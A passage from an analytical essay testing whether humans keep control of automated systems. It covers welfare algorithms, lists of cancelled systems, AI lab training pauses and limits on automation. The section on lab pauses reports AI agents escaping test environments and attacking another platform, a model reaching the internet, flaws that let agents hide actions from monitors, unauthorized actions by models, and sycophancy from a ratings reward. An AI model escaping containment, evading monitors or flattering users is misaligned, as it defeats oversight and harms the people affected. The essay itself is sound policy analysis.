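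The ruling came 22 months after the coalition sued and six years after the law took effect. In April 2020 the state secretary told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that she would not appeal. One reason she gave was that SyRI had not proved itself in fighting fraud, so the government gave up very little by withdrawing it.

A system similar to SyRI may have stayed in use. Lighthouse Reports' investigation *The Algorithm Addiction* found that ministries and benefit agencies had singled out dozens of low-income neighbourhoods for much the same profiling. The risk indicators included being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. Lawyers and members of the original coalition told the journalists that the government had kept using a slightly adapted SyRI after the ruling. The minister responded by announcing an external review.

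### Robodebt

From 2015 the Australian government used software to look for people who had received too much in benefits. The scheme, later known as Robodebt, took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared it with the income they had reported. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaging put their income at A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so they appeared to have been earning while on benefits. The government sent them a debt notice, and they had to prove that they owed nothing.

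According to *Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee's report calling for a royal commission, the government raised about A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against some 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* reports that the royal commission later identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices.

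The people who received the notices saw the problem first, and many complained. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the inquiry written by Australia's banking and insurance regulator, says that heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely on the basis of averaging. Witnesses told the inquiry that officials had ignored serious questions about the scheme's legality, according to The New Daily (2023). The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

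Robodebt was part of a package meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years. Besides the settlement, Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* lists A$971 million in costs to government agencies, A$112 million in compensation and A$30 million for the inquiry. Some of these items may overlap, but the agencies' costs alone were almost two thirds of the planned saving. Nearly all of these costs came from having run the scheme, whereas the gradual scenarios concern what is lost by doing without a system. By withdrawing Robodebt, the government mostly gave up money it had no right to collect.

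The 2019 announcement ended one method of raising debts, leaving room for other kinds of automated checking. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, was cautious about whether reform could prevent a repeat. In her preface, published in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that preventing one would depend on "the will of the government of the day".

### Two lists of abandoned systems

The largest collection comes from the Data Justice Lab, a research group. Its report *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated systems that public bodies had cancelled or paused in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. The researchers found them by asking experts for examples and searching the web, mostly in 2020. Of the 61 systems, 32 were in policing and law, and 12 dealt with welfare and benefit fraud.

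Only 31 of the 61 cancellations came after the system had gone into use. Three came during development and nine after a pilot. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, that seem to have come before any use, although some of the police forces concerned may have tried the technology unofficially. Those 18 show that people can refuse a technology, but not that they can remove one they depend on.

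Most cancellations had several causes:

| Reason or influence | Cancellations, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action, including new bans | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
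| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The supplier withdrew the product | 3 |

The most common reason, that the software didn't work, is also the least informative about control, because scrapping such software is easy to justify and the scenarios are mainly about systems that work well by every available measure. The legal figure is also easy to misread, because nine of the 19 cases were bans passed by city councils. The other ten were legal challenges, eight of which had succeeded.

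Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against algorithms used by companies and governments. When they wrote, 24 of the algorithms had been dropped somewhere and 16 were still in use. Including campaigns that hadn't succeeded makes the study more useful than a list of cancellations. But 24 out of 40 isn't a success rate, because the researchers chose well-documented cases from a range of fields and stopped adding cases when they were no longer learning anything new.

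Their definition of abandonment is also broad. PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will happen, counts as abandoned because some cities dropped it, although public records showed that the company still had contracts with dozens of others. One month after the Los Angeles police stopped using it, the company changed its name to Geolitica. At least one case seems to contain an error. Johnson and colleagues write that SyRI falsely labelled thousands of people as fraudsters, but that description better fits a separate Dutch scandal over childcare benefits.

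Most owners who dropped an algorithm did so by choice, though few explained why in public. Withdrawals forced by courts or regulators took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut disabled people's care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on experts before they secured a settlement. Companies withdrew consumer products faster than governments withdrew systems used on people who might not know about them. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were also much easier to drop than software that other processes relied on.

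Stopping a system seldom undid what it had already done. In most cases the owners never reconsidered past decisions, though the English exam grades were an exception. Oregon stopped using a child-welfare screening tool soon after a critical news story, but as far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, the state didn't reopen the cases that staff had closed with the tool's help.

### What the lists leave out

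Neither list can show how often public bodies withdraw systems, because nobody knows how many they run. The 31 withdrawals in the Data Justice Lab study would be about one in ten if the countries it covered had 300 automated systems in use, but about one in a thousand if they had 30,000. Redden and colleagues found few public registers that could narrow this range. Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York had them, and France was preparing one.

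Visible failures are also over-represented because they are easier for researchers to find and easier to reverse, since someone can point to the victim. A system that made slightly worse decisions for millions of people might never attract a campaign, and one that worked well while the staff who used to do the job retired would not attract one either.

The most serious limitation is that in all three cases people could still do the work without the system. Teachers had already graded every student. Dutch investigators had plenty of practice without SyRI, since only 22 of 160 earlier anti-fraud projects had used it or its precursors. Australian officials could check what a person had earned in each fortnight instead of assuming an average. The exam model produced one summer's grades, SyRI completed a handful of projects, and Robodebt lasted about four years. None resembles a system that an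 agency has relied on heavily for a decade. More cases of this kind would add very little, because the reversals share a cause.

A few cases show the beginnings of dependence. After a court ruled against a care-allocation algorithm in Arkansas, officials had to rebuild skills by hurriedly training human assessors to replace it. In Indiana, a welfare system denied benefits to thousands of people, but its contract tied the state to the supplier, and the two fought a long and expensive court battle. Both states eventually abandoned their systems.

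The chatbot Tessa is a small but more worrying example. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association dismissed its helpline staff and planned to direct people to Tessa. Days later an activist posted screenshots in which the chatbot recommended counting calories, and the association shut it down within two days. The withdrawal was one of the fastest in either list, but the people who might have taken the work back had just lost their jobs, so counting only withdrawals would make Tessa look like more of a success for human control than it was.

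### Courts, journalists and voters

Critics can reply that the reasons for these withdrawals matter more than their number. Courts, journalists and voters forced governments to give up systems they had wanted to keep. In the scenarios, these mechanisms fail, but they provide the negative feedback that Jedlička thinks the scenarios leave out. Among the 31 systems already in use by public bodies, critical media coverage contributed to 17 cancellations, and a government review or legal challenge led to 18.

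SyRI is the best case for this reply. Christiano worries about systems whose harm nobody can demonstrate, but the Dutch court didn't need proof that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. It ruled against the system because outsiders couldn't check how it worked. A court that applied this standard to more capable AI could stop a system before its errors became visible. The later profiling weakens the case, because a ruling against one system achieves much less if the government can continue with a similar one.

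Robodebt supports the critics in another way, because the government defended the scheme for years against people who had little money or influence and still lost. But welfare recipients needed about three years from the time the criticism became widespread, while the students won in four days. Perhaps politicians were more afraid of students and their parents. It may also have helped that every A-level student got the bad news on the same morning, while debt notices arrived one household at a time. If the first explanation is right, correction works best for people who already have influence, and would work less well if most humans lost theirs.

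Proponents can fairly reply that the judges and journalists in these cases did not rely on AI to understand what was happening, and that the governments still needed people's votes and work. Kulveit and colleagues predict that correction will weaken once those conditions no longer hold. So although the withdrawals are fairly strong evidence that control worked in the recent past, they only weakly support the view that it will last.

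The evidence would be stronger if a court stopped a well-performing AI system even though the court's own clerks, expert witnesses and legal researchers all relied on AI. It would be stronger still if the agency using the system complied despite substantial losses and didn't bring in a close substitute.

### A better record

A useful record would start with a register of the systems in use and track each one, including those that never cause a scandal.

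| Measure | How to calculate it | What would count against the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal rate | Systems withdrawn in a year per 100 in use | Agencies go on withdrawing long-established systems, including ones that perform well |
| Success rate | Share of serious attempts at withdrawal that succeed | It stays high for systems in heavy use for ten years or more |
| Time to reversal | Time from the first documented warning to the last automated decision | It doesn't grow as systems take over more of the work |
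| Cost of reversal | Extra spending, delays and mistakes in the first year without the system | It stays affordable after the staff who once did the work have left |
| Replacement | Who or what does the work one year and five years later | People do it, or a system that they chose and could also remove |

The withdrawal rate would be the easiest measure to misread, because it would probably fall as systems aged even if agencies weren't becoming dependent on them. Agencies tend to drop their worst systems early. A fall in the share of attempted withdrawals that succeed would be a better sign of dependence, since it excludes agencies that didn't want to withdraw a system. But some agencies might stop trying once they expected to fail, so the record should also include withdrawals that officials considered and rejected.

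Times to reversal are misleading if they cover only campaigns that succeeded. Suppose six out of ten campaigns succeed after one, one, two, two, three and three years, and the other four are still going after six. The successful campaigns took two years on average, but the average for all ten is already 3.6 years and will rise until the last one ends. In Jordan, the government changed an algorithm for allocating cash assistance after complaints but was still using it when Johnson and colleagues published their study, so a list of withdrawals would leave that campaign out.

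Refunds and compensation should also be counted separately, because they measure the harm a system did, whereas the scenarios predict that the work itself will become hard to do without the system. Counting them together would make Robodebt look very difficult to reverse, when the main obstacle was that the government didn't want to reverse it.

Agencies could measure how hard it is to withdraw a system without waiting for a scandal. Johnson and colleagues recommend that owners prepare and budget for a backup plan in case they have to stop using an algorithm. An agency could test its plan by switching a system off for a week each year and having its ordinary staff do the work, starting with decisions that are easy to correct. If the backlog and the number of mistakes stayed about the same from year to year, even as experienced staff retired, that would be direct evidence against growing dependence.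 The test would also cover systems that work well, which matter most to the scenarios and are least likely to appear on a list of failures.

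## What paused training and withdrawn models show

AI companies are a harder test of human control than governments. A company that stops work on a model may lose customers to a rival that carries on, a risk governments don't face when they drop an algorithm. If Critch is right about competitive pressure, AI companies should find it difficult to stop even when they want to.

### Removing GPT-4o

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users complained, and within three days OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

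In an account of the episode published that May, OpenAI blamed the way it had trained the update. It had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores that steer training. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so the new score weakened the influence of the main one, which had kept flattery in check. The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and people who tried it before its general release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

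The reversal was fast because the replacement already existed, as with England's exam grades. The reversal is only weak evidence of control because the flattery was blatant, and a milder version could have raised the ratings without provoking complaints.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who treated the old model as a companion. About a day later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could have it back, and he soon promised plenty of notice before any future removal. But in January 2026 OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. It retired the model on 13 February despite new protests, though business customers could use it in custom chatbots until April.

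In August, customers got a company to change its decision to remove an AI system. This is a form of human influence, but they used it to keep the system running. Their attachment delayed the removal by six months. By then nearly everyone had moved to a newer model, so the retirement doesn't show that people could do without AI models.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then paused part of its training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on scored tasks) for two weeks for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI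 delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. On 3 September, six days after the large run restarted, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI built the model in its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips.

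OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays". Experts told Fortune that investigating the attack had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, a run on 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day, so the investigation cost about as much as one to three days of such a run. The new monitoring is ongoing, and OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

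Under the monitoring rules, if an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This default gives them more protection than the Polish clerks had. But much of the monitoring is automated, and OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon. In Christiano's account, people keep repairing the system for years, but they increasingly depend on AI to do it.

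A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It also stopped the use of frontier models inside the company. The pause ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training.

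Outsiders could confirm little of this. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. The length of the pause is also uncertain. An eleven-day pause would have started on 20 September, but Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian wire report, puts the decision on the following Friday, which would make the pause six days long.

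OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). This is stronger evidence of control than a training pause, since OpenAI had already paid to build the model and could have sold it. But Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the related GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, about seven weeks after the news broke. Dropping the earlier release achieved much less if OpenAI relaxed its safety tests than if GPT-6.2 passed the ones GPT-6.1 had failed.

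### Anthropic's pauses and its weaker promise

Anthropic paused some training in the summer after its Claude models took unauthorized actions during security tests. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

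On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. It wanted at least six more weeks to align the model better and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January.

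Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and began moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic had released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

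Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities, once committed it to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the new version of the policy, it need not pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that a developer that paused alone could leave the world less safe if less careful developers continued.

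Anthropic weakened its own safety rule and gave its rivals' behaviour as the reason, which is the mechanism Critch describes. But it paused repeatedly in the months after it dropped the promise. Amodei has also said that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches. The presence or absence of a written commitment seems to be a poor guide to what a company will do.

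### Calls to slow down together

Companies would lose less by slowing down if their rivals did the same. In the summer of 2026, employees and executives of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for more coordination. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

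Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which followed on 12 September, proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that industry and democratic governments jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek to cooperate with China on safety. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. In the November essay, he also asked for legislation.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree to cap capability until they can monitor their models better. One measure he suggested is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame points out that companies train on different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing its score. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Their statement set no threshold, timeline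 or means of enforcement, according to Tech Trenches.

These appeals count against any version of the scenario in which the people in charge fail to notice the danger. They also suggest that each company feels unable to slow down enough alone. Amodei recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build its successors, but his company, Anthropic, has adopted a 14-day wait. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investors and competition. Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment that Anthropic may extend, so it will be informative to see whether it reaches the recommended length while rivals have no such rule.

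### Control, or a short delay

The case that people are still in control is stronger than the short pauses suggest. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on important models for about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July, when it discovered the July attack, and 1 October. It also refused to sell a finished product. Anthropic's November delay is the most informative of the training pauses because no accident forced the company to act.

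The other pauses are weaker evidence. In Christiano's scenarios, people respond to early failures, so a pause after an incident is likely whether or not people are losing control of AI. OpenAI's first pause and Anthropic's summer pause also came within weeks of each other, after similar accidents, so they should count as little more than one observation.

The delays are also small compared with how much development has sped up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, a year with six weeks of no progress would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. METR's estimates range from 1.3 to 3 times, and even the lowest gives about 60 weeks.

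It isn't clear that investors saw the November delay as a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% the day the essay came out, but Tech Trenches notes that the company's prospectus had disclosed the delay a month earlier and that index funds had to buy the shares that day regardless. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how much Anthropic lost by delaying.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. His ability to arrange a six-week delay is only limited reassurance if he, as the head of a leading company, thinks a general stop is infeasible.

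The pauses provide even less evidence about dependence on AI, since none of them took away a product that customers were using. OpenAI's September pause came closest to a test, because AI agents now do much of the research at companies like it. If OpenAI published how much its work slowed during those 11 days, outsiders could see how well its staff manage without its best models.

Most of these decisions belonged to a few executives, so they say little about everyone else's influence.

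### What a more convincing pause would look like

| Feature | 2026 cases | What would count against the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Length | At least six weeks planned for training; about four months for the release of Mythos | A training pause outlasts the company's lead, and it continues after a rival releases a better model |
| Cost | Delays, reassigned staff and extra computing | The company loses customers or revenue and still finishes the safety work |
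| Scope | Smaller research and product releases mostly continued | The company stops using its best models internally for months, and its staff can keep up essential work |
| Independence | The company chose the dates and decided when it was safe to resume | Outsiders verify the pause and can refuse to let training restart |

The length of a pause is best judged against a company's lead. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead, a six-week pause would use up almost half its lead, and a four-month pause would put it behind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which is longer than the US lead over China and would probably require an international agreement.

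Anthropic's January deadline is an early test of Critch's argument. The argument would look weaker if a competitor pulled ahead before then and Anthropic still extended the delay. A restart on schedule would be hard to interpret unless someone outside the company could check the safety work.

Embedded evaluators could do that, but thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised. The 14-day wait would be easier to audit. Anthropic exempts safety research from it, so an evaluator would need a record of every job that used the new model during those two weeks, and the authority to decide which counted as safety research.

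## Do collective restrictions on AI hold under competition?

A collective restriction, such as a law or an industry-wide contract, binds even those who would rather not comply, whereas a company that pauses by choice can resume whenever it likes. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits on AI to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more value a limit sacrifices, the more reason companies have to evade it. If only some countries adopt it, the strongest economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. Critics such as Jedlička expect organized groups to win limits that change how AI spreads.

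Whether a limit's survival is evidence for either side depends on what it costs to keep. Roughly, a company complies as long as

s < p × c

where s is what it would save by breaking the limit, p is its chance of being caught, and c is what it would then lose through fines, strikes or a revoked licence. If s is close to zero, almost any limit will survive, and both sides would predict that. In the gradual scenarios, s rises as AI improves, while c may fall because strikes lose their force. A company can also escape the limit by moving the work somewhere it doesn't apply, or lose the work to a rival there.

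### Hollywood writers

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. It had proposed banning the use of AI to write or rewrite its members' material. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology instead, according to VICE's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI*.

The resulting contract lets studios use AI but removes much of the saving. A studio might want to generate a screenplay with AI and pay a writer the lower fee for a rewrite, but under the rules in WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, that person counts as the first writer, as if the AI draft didn't exist. Studios must also disclose any AI-generated material they give to writers, and can't require writers to use AI software. Writers may choose to use it if the studio agrees.

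The 2026 contract, the first negotiated since these rules took effect, keeps all of them until May 2030, by which time they will have lasted more than six and a half years. Studios must now also notify the guild if they license scripts to train commercial AI systems. The guild can ask to discuss payment, but the studios didn't commit to paying anything, according to Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años* (2026). Members approved the deal with 90.4% of 4,738 votes, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval*.

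The main concessions in 2026 were about health insurance. The studios agreed to $280 million in new contributions, while writers accepted higher premiums and a higher earnings threshold for coverage. Neither side seems to have given up much over AI, which suggests that the studios didn't yet find the 2023 rules very expensive. Although the 2023 strike shows how much writers would sacrifice to get those rules, it doesn't show what the studios would give up to keep them.

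Compliance is hard to check, because a writer who receives an undisclosed AI draft may assume a person wrote it. The contract also covers only the companies that signed it, so work could move to non-union producers or abroad. The Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild members ratify new contract with studios* (2026) reports that the industry was contracting and fewer writers were working. This doesn't show that the work went to AI or non-union producers, since studios were also making fewer films and programmes.

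The guild's own staff had meanwhile been on strike for two months, and AI protections were among their demands. Even an organization that campaigns for limits on AI may hesitate to accept those limits when it is the employer.

### Dockworkers

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts are a better test, because the machines that could replace them are already in use elsewhere. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), struck for three days in October 2024. Members later approved a six-year contract with nearly 99% of the vote, according to Fortune (2025). The contract raises top pay from $39 to $63 an hour and runs until September 2030.

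USMX's *Master Contract*, the agreement between the union and the port employers' alliance, bans fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, as well as remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes. The previous contract, which began in 2018, also banned full automation, so that ban has lasted eight years. But "fully automated" means "devoid of human interaction", so a terminal with a few people watching screens might still be allowed.

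For other new technology, the union can delay and bargain but has no final veto. An employer must give notice before buying the equipment and then negotiate locally for up to 120 days. If the talks fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute. If it doesn't, an arbitrator makes a binding decision.

The staffing rules limit employers more directly. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, workers lift and place containers by video feed, so employers can assign several yard cranes to one person, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. The new contract requires a separate operator for each new crane of this kind whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. Cranes already in use keep their existing staffing.

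The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes. If one person could otherwise run three of them, and the one-operator rule applied throughout the shift, the port would need 36 operators per shift instead of 12. At $54 an hour, the top rate from October 2026, and 2,000 hours a year, the extra 24 operators would cost about $2.6 million a year in basic wages. Running two shifts would double that to $5.2 million.

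The fine for breaking the technology rules is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A port running two shifts would therefore save money by breaking the staffing rule and paying the fine. The union may also withhold labour from a terminal that violates the rules and refuses to acknowledge it, which is a larger threat than the fine.

The union had said it would not accept even semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6 Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*. It then agreed to let employers use more semi-automated cranes in exchange for higher pay and an operator for each new crane.

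In April 2025 union members in Norfolk, Virginia, found semi-automated cranes being installed without the notice the contract required, according to the union's lawsuit, described in Virginia Mercury's *Labor union sues Port of Virginia, CEO over alleged contract violations* (2025). State law bars public agencies from bargaining with unions, so the port authority had created a separate company to run the terminals and sign the contract. The company said it couldn't comply because the authority was buying the equipment, and the authority said it wasn't bound by the contract.

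A federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in February 2026 without deciding whether anyone had broken the contract, and the union may file again. Chirls, in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*, reports that the judge dismissed it mainly on technical aspects of the filing. The union had called Virginia the most resistant port between Maine and Texas and, if so, other ports were complying better. The case still shows how an employer can weaken a limit by splitting itself in two.

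The separate dockworkers' union on the West Coast has accepted automation. Employers there gained an explicit right to automate in 2008, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA Summary Letter to Los Angeles Board of Harbor Commissioners* (2019), and driverless trucks and cranes now operate at a terminal in Long Beach. The ILA's president showed a video with the claim that automation had eliminated about 600 dockworkers' jobs in Los Angeles and Long Beach. S&P Global reported that the shipping company Maersk replied with figures showing that the number of dockworkers paid there had grown.

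If the eastern limits on automation were driving away cargo, western ports should gain. Los Angeles and Long Beach set records in September 2026, but The Maritime Executive's *ILWU Watchmen May Strike at LA/Long Beach* attributes the surge partly to drought at the Panama Canal and lower tariffs, so the records aren't good evidence that the limits sent cargo west. The eastern contract also covers competing ports from Maine to Texas, so an employer in Savannah can't undercut one in New York by automating fully. This makes the limit easier to keep than one at a single port.

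Workers can also keep a claim on the proceeds of automation long after they lose the work. Under an older part of the contract, employers have paid a "container royalty" since 1960 on cargo that arrives in containers packed by people outside the union, to compensate dockworkers for jobs lost to containers. But the original royalty is still $1 a ton, and a dollar in 1960 bought about as much as $11 does today. Dockworkers also kept the power to stop the ports throughout those 66 years.

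### Facial recognition in American cities

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to ban its departments from using facial recognition. The law also set stricter requirements for other surveillance tools. According to Fortune (2019), one reason was a licence-plate reader error that led six officers to force a woman to her knees at gunpoint and cost the city $500,000 in settlements.

The ban is still in place, but police have got round it by asking other forces to run searches for them. According to FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help*, a 2024 Washington Post investigation found that San Francisco's police had done this five times since 2019, without getting a match, and that police in Austin, Texas, had done it at least 13 times since 2020. These counts come from police records, so they may be incomplete. San Francisco's former district attorney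 Chesa Boudin told the Post, "Police are using it but not saying they are using it."

Even so, the ban probably reduced searches a great deal. New York's police, who had no such ban, reported 9,850 requests for face searches in 2019. Adjusted for population, that would be about 1,000 a year in San Francisco, where documented searches averaged about one a year. Even if the true number were 50 times higher, it would be a twentieth of New York's rate. The comparison is rough, because the two forces might have used the technology differently even without a ban.

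Other places later loosened their restrictions. New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, then allowed police to use it for violent crimes in July 2022, after killings had risen. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using it without the legislature's approval, then allowed it under conditions a year later. New Orleans police later got around the city's remaining limits by using a private network of AI cameras. Shortly before the Post published an investigation, they said they would suspend its use, according to The Marshall Project (2025), which adds that supporters credited the cameras with a pronounced drop in crime.

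Police forces don't lose customers to rivals, so these cases aren't direct tests of competition. They support the first part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, that people try harder to get round a limit when they think it has serious drawbacks for them. New Orleans relaxed its ban when violent crime made the ban's drawbacks look serious. Access to the technology is also cheap. The Marshall Project reports that at least one city considered giving software companies millions of jail booking photos in return for free use.

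### Italy's order and the EU's law

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. It restored the service on 28 April after publishing more information about its use of data, giving people a way to object to training on their data, and adding an age check.

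The order ended after four weeks because OpenAI met the authority's conditions, which shows that one regulator could make a leading AI company change its product.

The ban also briefly reduced Italian developers' output. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the coding output of developers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. The use of tools for getting around internet blocks also rose, so some use of the banned service seems to have continued through foreign connections. This would make a long national ban on an online service difficult to enforce. The drop in output was too short to show whether Italian firms would have lost business.

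The European Union's AI Act includes some limits that cost companies little and others that cost them a lot, so the two can be compared within one law. Since February 2025 it has banned several uses of AI, including most systems that infer people's emotions at work or school and systems that build facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately. The largest fine for breaking these bans is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans cost most companies little because few depended on the banned uses.

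The Act's rules for high-risk AI affect many more businesses. They cover areas such as hiring, credit and essential public services, and require documentation, risk management and human oversight. Most were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier moved the two main deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

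The EU therefore extended its list of bans while delaying duties that would have cost companies more. Kulveit and colleagues would expect this, but there is another explanation. The European Commission said the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. That explanation will be much weaker if the standards exist in late 2027 and the EU delays the duties again.

### California and the White House

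In September 2026 California banned employers from relying on AI alone to fire someone. A year earlier Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill on automated decisions at work, objecting that its notification requirements were unfocused and covered even harmless tools.

A company can comply with the new ban by having a manager approve each dismissal. This costs little, so the company has hardly any reason to leave the state, and the ban's survival would be weak evidence against the stopgap prediction. The ban will protect workers only if managers really review the cases, and it is too recent for a record of compliance.

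The federal measure from the same month is even weaker. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee AI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as self-policing. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so c in the inequality is little more than embarrassment. If a company kept a costly promise under these conditions, that would be strong evidence that competition isn't decisive. The auditor could supply that evidence by publishing a case in which a company delayed a profitable system because of the accord.

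### Which limits cost something to keep

| Restriction | Who could gain by breaking or avoiding it | Cost of keeping it so far | Value as a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dockworkers' automation terms | Port employers; competing ports on other coasts | Extra operators and slower adoption | Moderate |
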